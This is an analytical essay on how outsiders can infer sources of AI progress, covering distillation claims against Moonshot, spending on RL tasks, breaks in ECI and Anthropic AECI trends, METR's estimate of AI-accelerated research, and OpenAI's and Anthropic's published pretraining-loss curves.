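OpenAI's position on whether Moonshot had distilled its models changed over the summer. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, criticised K3's release but, according to 李, accepted that distillation could not explain the model's performance. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

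Moonshot could have designed a better architecture and also trained on Claude's answers, so these claims don't all conflict, but none of them gives the size of the effect. Researchers who spoke to the *South China Morning Post* in July pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Only Moonshot could run the ablation that would measure distillation's contribution, by retraining K3 without outputs from other companies' models. ByteDance might offer a rough comparison, because it reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But it differs from Moonshot in so many other ways that a gap between their models would be hard to interpret.

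### What spending on data reveals

Companies also buy data openly, and outsiders know a little about what they pay. Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers of data to AI labs, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. This is one supplier's total revenue, so it doesn't show what any one lab bought or how much the data improved its models.

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered answers about RL tasks from 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them. Several put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website for a model to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. A lab that wants to be the only buyer pays four to five times as much. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments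 over the following year.

At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. If each used $2,400 of compute, as Erdil and colleagues estimate, RL on them would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. That range is too wide to infer much about how far Anthropic scaled up RL, even if it spent the full $1 billion on tasks.

Data's share of spending is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's R&D compute was on course to cost about $19 billion in 2026, so RL environments are probably a small part of a frontier lab's budget. But if environments and compute are complements, a lab that saved $1 billion on environments could waste much of what it spent on compute.

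Even the suppliers often don't know what their customers do with the tasks. A lab can use a task for RL, or have a model solve it and fine-tune another model on the solution. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much of each his customers did. Another had seen labs move substantially more of the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Tasks made in-house never appear as purchases.

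## What breaks in benchmark trends can show

Outsiders rarely see what a developer bought or how it trained a model, but they can see when models improved. An analyst can plot the best benchmark score so far against time, look for a date after which the line rises more steeply, and ask what developers changed around then. The inference works only if the change in slope is real, outsiders know when the suspected cause arrived, and no other possible cause arrived at the same time, though one usually did.

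### The break of September 2024

The best-known case is the ECI frontier, which sped up from about 6 points a year to about 14 when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found this break by sorting models into two groups, not by searching for a date. It counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. It then fitted a straight line to the models in each group that set a record on release, 10 in one group and 13 in the other.

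The two lines overlap for a few months, so we can compare them on the same day. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. The break therefore includes both a steeper slope and a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

The jump makes the break hard to date. If we extend the two lines backwards, they meet in early February 2024, seven months before anyone could buy a reasoning model. Any method that forces the lines to join will tend to date the break too early. This may be why an earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. Taken literally, that date would rule out o1 as the cause.

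The old slope is also uncertain, because it rests on ten models and GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 rises 3.9 points a year if GPT-4 is at the top of that interval and 8.6 if it is at the bottom. Even 8.6 is well short of 14, so the acceleration looks real, although its size is uncertain.

### The same test on four measures

A bend in one index could come from how its makers built it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore ran a stricter test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted them using only data up to a cut-off date, checked their predictions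 for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. If one of those curves is right, progress sped up gradually and there is no break date to match to any event.

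METR's measure may have its own distortion, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A model improving at a steady rate would pass through that range quickly and then appear to slow down. GPT-4 was already in the range in 2023, so the distortion should have produced a slowdown once the frontier left it. Epoch found a speedup instead, which makes the acceleration in time horizons more believable.

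WeirdML showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its trend best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under these limits. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and maths, where a program can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply. If the speed-up appears only where developers can apply RL, that is some evidence that RL caused it. Longer reasoning alone is a less natural explanation, because neither limit stops a model from thinking at length before it submits code. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

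### Three changes in the same few months

Epoch AI calls the reasoning split imperfect. Within a few months, developers used much more RL in post-training, models began to write out their reasoning before answering, and developers used more inference compute on each answer. Because the three changes came so close together, the date of a break in the trend can't show how much each one contributed. A longer series of scores wouldn't help either, because nearly every leading model since then has had all three.

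Comparing models that share a base can at least rule out pretraining as the source of a gain. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points above V3, and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 5.7 points above the ordinary version released in the same month. The "Thinking" version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about 1 point above the ordinary version. The first two gains are a little larger than the 4.7-point jump in the frontier, so RL and longer reasoning together could have produced the whole jump without a better base model.

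SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training and more RL drove 18 months of OpenAI's gains. The last version of GPT-4o scored 129.4 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150, so if the claim is right, OpenAI gained about 21 points without a new base model. GPT-4.5, which had a far larger pretraining run, scored only 8 points above GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis credits RL alone, but the 21-point gain also depends on the longer reasoning that RL made useful, and on whatever OpenAI learned about data and tasks in those 18 months.

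### OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025

Looking at each company separately gives a little more evidence, because they may not have adopted the same methods at the same time. In a November 2026 LessWrong shortform post, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found that the industry's 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose trend became about twice as steep and whose models took over the frontier, while Anthropic's trend did not change. In late 2025, Anthropic's trend became about twice as steep too. Because that trend had been rising slightly faster than OpenAI's to begin with, Anthropic then overtook OpenAI.

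No company sped up twice, and nostalgebraist thinks one explanation should cover both OpenAI's speedup and Anthropic's. AI coding assistants were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's. He suggests that each company's trend steepened when it began using RL for reasoning on a large scale, which Anthropic did about a year after OpenAI.

The scores in Epoch's dataset, which runs to August 2026, partly support him. Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22.4 points a year to Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends twelve days earlier, at Opus 4.8, the ratio falls to 1.3. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from one model. nostalgebraist had a few more months of releases to look at.

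OpenAI's figures are even more sensitive to where the trend lines start and end. Scores for its older-style models rose 5.8 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while scores for its reasoning models rose 15.6 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, 2.7 times as fast. If the older-style line ends at the August 2024 GPT-4o instead, it rises only 2 points a year, and the reasoning models' scores rise almost eight times as fast.

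His explanation also has a problem with dates. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points above the Sonnet released four months earlier. If RL for reasoning bends trends, Anthropic's trend should have bent then. He can answer that the bend comes when a company scales RL up, which may be much later than when it starts. That may well be true, but outsiders don't know when Anthropic scaled up its RL, so they can't use the date to test his explanation.

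### Moving the break by one model

In April 2026, Anthropic began measuring bends in its trend in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on capabilities and safety that accompanies a new model). Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the AECI, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It kept only the Claude models that advanced its own frontier, fitted a line on each side of a break, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the break. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the method, lists the slopes.

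| Model at the break | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

When the break moves by one model, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the later slope more than doubles, because only Mythos Preview then lies beyond the break. The earlier slope hardly changes, because it rests on many models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the card, estimates a gain of about 8 points from Anthropic's chart for the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, or 48 points a year. Over such a short interval, the announcement date also affects the rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32 points a year.

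Mythos Preview's score was uncertain too. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it, and Anthropic worried most that a different but equally reasonable selection of benchmarks would have given a different score. Anthropic found that removing groups of benchmarks or models left the slope ratio fairly stable. It also refitted the index at each past release to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out.

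The essay also notes that Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was on the old trend. If better methods across the company had caused the jump, an Opus model from the same month would probably have improved too. A larger base model, specific to Mythos, would explain both results. The essay considers this likely and adds that the gain might then be temporary. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review from the same spring, likewise calls Mythos a single data point that might reflect an unsustainable increase in training compute. Outsiders can't use a capability index to separate a better base model from better RL, because the index measures finished models. Pretraining loss depends only on the base model.

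### AI that speeds up AI research

Many people instead think Anthropic's bend comes from its researchers working much faster now that Claude writes and runs their code. The timing is plausible, since Anthropic reports that the amount of code per engineer was flat until 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code, and rose more steeply in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But RL on coding tasks would also make Claude a better programmer, so the dates can't separate a speed-up due to RL from one due to AI assistance.

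The source of capability gains matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic crosses it if its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and if AI research assistance, rather than extra compute, plausibly explains the difference.

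In April Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the bend. It had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said they had worked without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic had also followed up internal claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries on its own, and found that the model had contributed less than claimed.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 reached a different conclusion about a later period. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports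 that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

That last concession is compatible with nostalgebraist's account. If other factors mostly caused the bend in late 2025, RL could have been the main one, and the two accounts would disagree only about why progress was still fast a year later. Ruling out faster compute growth doesn't rule out RL, because a company can move compute from pretraining to RL, or buy better tasks, without its total compute growing any faster. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on RL and on the compute used for each kind of training, so it could notice such a shift far more easily than outsiders could. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so readers can't check it.

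The public data are also compatible with a mixture of a one-off jump and a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single step at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. He argues that METR's scores for unreleased models, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, rule this out. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller acceleration, with a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the same points well.

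### How much help a doubling would take

One way to test the AI explanation is to ask whether AI helps researchers enough to double the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, starts from the split between compute and algorithms. If each supplies half of normal progress and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and she assumes it matters as much as labour. Labour must then speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, which is four to nine times if algorithms speed up two to three times. She raises this to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

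Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, though the match depends on her assumptions. In April Anthropic put the gain at about 4 times and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain of about 40 times. The essay on Mythos quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher, who thought a 4-fold gain would speed up progress 1.75-fold. If the overall speed-up is the productivity gain raised to a fixed power, that power is about 0.19 on Anthropic's figures and 0.40 on Greenblatt's. A 12-fold gain would then speed up progress 1.6-fold on Anthropic's figures, which could explain only part of a 1.9-fold acceleration, and 2.7-fold on Greenblatt's, which could more than explain it.

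Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through RL, rather than from more research effort. He notes that anyone who doubts AI's contribution has to put more weight on this explanation, since something sped progress up.

### What OpenAI's trend should show

If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, it should also have helped OpenAI, which has models of similar ability. On the ECI, OpenAI gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 16.5 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so its trend had no second bend by then. This is only weak evidence against the AI explanation, because even METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since April.

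*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) later argued that OpenAI's own figures on its research from November 2026 should make people doubt METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July and changing about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. If AI had doubled the pace of research, one might expect many more experiments. But the number of experiments also depends on how much compute each researcher has. A company short of compute could progress faster without running more experiments if AI helped its researchers choose better ones, and neither token counts nor lines of code would show that.

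## What published pretraining loss shows

If developers published a base model's pretraining loss, outsiders could tell much more easily whether the model had improved, but closed labs rarely do. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a loss series going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly as groundwork for shared limits on AI development. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

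### From probabilities to a loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The test software looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" and takes its negative natural logarithm. It does the same for every token in the test text and averages the results:

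loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 the first time, 0.1 the second and 0.9 the third. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, so the loss is 1.03. The one bad guess supplies about three-quarters of it.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number. Here perplexity is about 2.8, which means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

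The loss also measures how small a file the model could compress the text into. A token with probability p needs at least −log₂ p bits, and Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that standard coding methods come within a couple of bits of the minimum total for a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 could store the same text in 23% less space than one with a loss of 0.99. Pachocki builds his argument on this. He thinks of pretraining as training a compressor, and of most other AI methods as ways to harness the resulting intelligence.

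Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on RL. Long reasoning doesn't lower it either, according to OpenAI's post as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). So the changes that came with reasoning models and steepened the ECI's trend in 2024 should have little effect on loss. But a lower loss doesn't show which part of pretraining improved, because a larger model, more text, cleaner text and a better network design can all reduce it.

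### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI tested 13 of its base models on one fixed set of text from its own codebase. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, reported that the GPT-4.5 team had earlier relied on OpenAI's internal code for testing because the company deliberately keeps it out of the training data, so a model can't do well just by remembering it.

The table gives the published values for some of the models. Most come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarizes Kaplan's reply, and the rest from overfeed.news.

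| Base model of | Released | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 2026 | 0.76 |

Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception in that period is GPT-4.5, which had a far larger pretraining run. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for an unreleased OpenAI model.

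GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. If we count only models that set a new low, OpenAI made no progress on this measure for more than a year after GPT-4.5, and nearly all of the recent improvement came after April 2026.

### How sharp the bend is

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving out the unreleased model. The fit put the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

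Choosing different models to represent the slow period can widen the range further. Each row below compares one choice with METR's later rate of 0.156.

| Slow period measured from | Fall in loss per year | Later rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 0.051 | 3 |
| METR's line through all the models | 0.022 | 7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.017 | 9 |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 0.004 | about 40 |

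The last row is the least reliable, because the published figure for GPT-4 has only two decimal places, and rounding alone could put the multiple anywhere between 25 and 100. The first row includes the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which happened in a few months. The fall is faster in 2026 in every version, but the "seven times" figure comes from one particular fit.

The later line covers at most nine months. METR's method also forces the two lines to meet, so if loss dropped in a single step when one new base model arrived, the fit would show a steep slope instead. Outsiders won't be able to tell a step from a slope until OpenAI publishes figures for later models.

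### AI assistance or a backlog

More efficient pretraining would lower the loss without a bigger run, so it is an obvious explanation for the fall among people who think AI is speeding up AI research. One METR employee, writing personally under the name Tenobrus, said that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to be better compute efficiency.

The timing fits this account poorly at the start of the break and better later. Large pretraining runs take three or four months by most outside estimates, so a model released in March 2026 began training around the end of 2025, and the ideas behind it are older still. Coding agents were much weaker then. Pachocki himself puts the big effect in the future, writing that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The speed-up that METR attributed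 to AI was at Anthropic, not OpenAI.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, finished around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could combine the ideas from that research. It also had far more computing power than it had used for earlier pretraining runs, so it could follow up with a few larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for those runs. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

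The published figures give gw some support. A straight line from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5 reaches 0.79 in November 2026, close to where OpenAI's released models ended up. On this reading, OpenAI was off the trend during the years at 0.90, when it built reasoning models on cheap base models, and returned to it in 2026. But a line through two points is weak evidence, and one of them, GPT-4.5, was so expensive that OpenAI's next flagship was probably smaller.

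The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If loss has been falling mainly because OpenAI had a backlog of old ideas and spare computing power, it should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used them up. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fall should continue or get steeper as the models improve. A steep fall in 2027 wouldn't be conclusive, though, because OpenAI could also be paying for much larger runs.

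### Whether the bend is an artefact

Toby Ord, who doubted that RL would scale well, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer and admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to one with about 200,000. The larger vocabulary lets the tokenizer cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. A model that predicts the file equally well has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96.

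If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The harder tokens would then have hidden some real improvement in the base model during the flat stretch. Under that 5% assumption, the "about 40" in the table above falls to about 6. The tokenizer could explain part of the contrast between the two periods, but not the fall after GPT-5.2 unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

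The test set's small size probably matters less for the trend than its narrowness, since it contains only code from one company. Size matters less because all the models were tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all of their losses in the same direction. Ord has also argued that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability improves.

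Patel and Han (2026) faced the same problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which compares models trained on different datasets from 2019 to 2025. They used multiple-choice tests because they judged that loss on a fixed text would unfairly favor models whose training data resembled that text. In their runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Frontier models are vastly larger, but if something similar holds for them, much of OpenAI's fall in loss could be due to changes in training data, and some of that could be specific to code.

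Some evidence from open models suggests that code is a fair stand-in for other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, computed the loss of 19 open base models on code, on web text and on a miscellaneous mixture, using only text from after the models' training data ended and correcting for tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, and his conclusions were much the same whichever one he used. This may not hold for OpenAI, which earns much of its money from coding agents and may have changed its training mix more sharply than these developers did.

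### Turning loss into compute

It would be useful to know how much extra compute a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 represents. Researchers have good reason to think that a conversion exists. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls the regular fall in loss with growing compute one of the most important empirical findings in deep learning. The usual form is the one that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small models,

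L = m + A × C^(−α),

where m is the minimum possible loss, A and α are constants, and C is effective compute rather than training compute. Dividing one model's distance from the minimum by another's gives

C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − m) / (L₂ − m))^(1/α).

With an exponent of 0.15 and a minimum loss of zero, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 requires (0.91 / 0.76)^6.67, or about 3 times as much effective compute. If the minimum is 0.6, the same fall nearly halves the gap above the minimum, from 0.31 to 0.16, and requires about 80 times as much. These estimates also depend heavily on the exponent.

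| Minimum loss | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6× | 3× | 2.5× |
| 0.3 | 17× | 7× | 4× |
| 0.5 | 95× | 21× | 10× |
| 0.6 | 750× | 82× | 27× |

Outsiders don't know the minimum loss for OpenAI's code. It can't be zero, since programmers choose names and comments that nobody could fully predict. It is presumably below 0.68, because Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Most of the minimums in the table are still possible. The next step, from 0.76 to 0.69, would take about twice as much effective compute if the minimum is zero and 46 times as much if it is 0.6.

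Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 doesn't give a reliable estimate of the minimum loss. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. At an exponent of 0.15, that should divide the distance from the minimum by 1.41, so a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.876 implies a minimum of 0.79. OpenAI has already gone below 0.79, so something in the calculation is wrong. The tokenizer could be the cause. If GPT-4.5 needed 5% fewer tokens for the same text, the minimum would be 0.64, which is possible. But that assumes OpenAI found no better training methods in the two years between the models, and any improvement in methods would raise the estimate. The exponent on this text may also be much smaller than 0.15, or GPT-4.5 may have been a disappointing run.

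Converting METR's two slopes is equally inconclusive. I assume a starting loss of 0.90 and the same exponent of 0.15 in both rows.

| Minimum loss | Growth in effective compute per year before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2× | 3.6× |
| 0.6 | 1.7× | about 130× |

The standard estimate for the whole field is growth of about 12 times a year. On either assumption, OpenAI's effective pretraining compute grew far more slowly than that before 2026, as gw's account would lead one to expect. Its growth may then have recovered modestly to a rate still below the field's average, or risen to ten times that average.

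Whatever the minimum loss is, the conversion implies that OpenAI's effective compute started growing faster, setting measurement problems aside. If effective compute grew by the same factor every year, the distance to the minimum would shrink by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall in loss would get smaller. OpenAI's yearly fall got much larger. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would help more than any curve fitting, because it would show how much of the growth in effective compute came from larger runs.

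### What RL does to the two measures

Kaplan's chart for Anthropic also shows loss falling over time. According to Techkoll, METR updated its analysis to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels can't be meaningfully compared. Comparing the slopes also requires care, because a fall of 0.05 is harder to achieve on a text where loss is already close to its minimum.

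The milder bend in Anthropic's curve is some evidence for the backlog explanation. Anthropic's researchers have coding agents at least as good as OpenAI's, so AI assistance should have bent their curve about as much. A company that never stopped improving its base models would have no backlog to release. But Anthropic's curve still seems to bend, which suggests that the backlog isn't the full explanation, although METR's wording is tentative.

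More importantly, Kaplan writes that large-scale RL produced big gains in capability, as measured by the ECI among other things, with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but oaoage gives their ECI scores as 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses within 0.002 of each other but a wider spread of scores, at 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

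*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Since the two models have the same pretraining loss, a better base model can't explain the difference, so the gain came after pretraining. But o3 also writes far more text before answering. Dividing the gain between RL and inference compute would require o3's scores at GPT-4o's answer length, and the split would still depend on which factor was counted first, as in the toy model.

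Ivanov put a number on this gap for open models. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted

index score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date).

The constant c, the yearly gain among models whose base models are equally good, came to 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) happened without any improvement in loss. The release date stands in for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including better RL, longer reasoning and distillation from closed models, so the 52% can't be credited to RL alone. Ivanov is also unsure whether the figure applies to closed models. At OpenAI, the share must have been much higher between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, since loss barely changed.

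His footnote gives a good example of how poorly loss can track ability in principle. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, but it could still be brilliant at everything else.

### Why the index did not bend in 2026

If loss fell several times faster in 2026, one would expect capability scores to have risen faster too. But METR found no break at that point in the ECI or in its METR Capability Index, according to Techkoll. This is puzzling because lower loss does seem to raise capability. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. METR's later slope implies that loss fell by about 0.12 from February to November 2026, which would add about 40 points at the same ratio. The normal trend of 14 to 17 points a year would add 10 to 13 over those nine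 months. The ratio isn't reliable that far from where it was measured, but even a quarter of the 40 points, added to the usual gains, would have nearly doubled the trend.

Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a research note on 5 December. They think models differ both in the quality of the base model, which loss measures, and in how much they improve when they can use more output tokens before finishing. Both indices let models write a great deal, so progress in using tokens raises the scores even when loss stays the same. The balance between base model quality and token use has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

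Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's index score rose 15 points in 2025, with 13 from better use of tokens and 2 from better base models, and another 15 in 2026, with 5 from tokens and 10 from base models. The index would rise in a straight line across both years, but pretraining loss would show a sharp break, and a plot of only the gain from extra tokens would show a slowdown.

This fits what we know about the period before 2026, when loss was flat and reasoning models took off. It is weaker for 2026, because the gain from tokens has to shrink by about as much as the gain from base models grows. The note is also a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. The two changes might offset each other because a company with a fixed number of chips and researchers has fewer left for RL when it puts more into pretraining. It also takes time to learn how to post-train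 a new base model, so some of the benefit may not have reached the index yet.

The index could also miss part of the gain if the best models are close to the ceiling on many of its benchmarks. Loss is not close to any such limit, but nobody can interpret a loss value until they see what a model with that loss can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote about OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

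Outsiders could test METR's hypothesis without loss figures by running OpenAI's models from the past three years on the same benchmarks, once with a tight limit on output tokens and once with a generous one. If the hypothesis is right, scores under the tight limit should roughly follow the loss curve, with little progress up to GPT-5.2 and a jump afterwards. The advantage of the generous limit should also have grown quickly until 2025 and slowly since. The older reasoning models would complicate the test because they learned to write at length and may do badly when cut short.

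## How outside estimates compared with later disclosures

Outsiders seldom learn how accurate their estimates were, because the companies keep the answers private. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI was an exception. He disclosed a limit on training compute along with Anthropic's loss curve, and most outside estimates for Claude models were above that limit.

### Anthropic's statement on 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, repeated the claim on X and added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to backslashN, McCandlish also said that the figure includes RL. Without that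 clarification, outsiders could have assumed it covered only pretraining.

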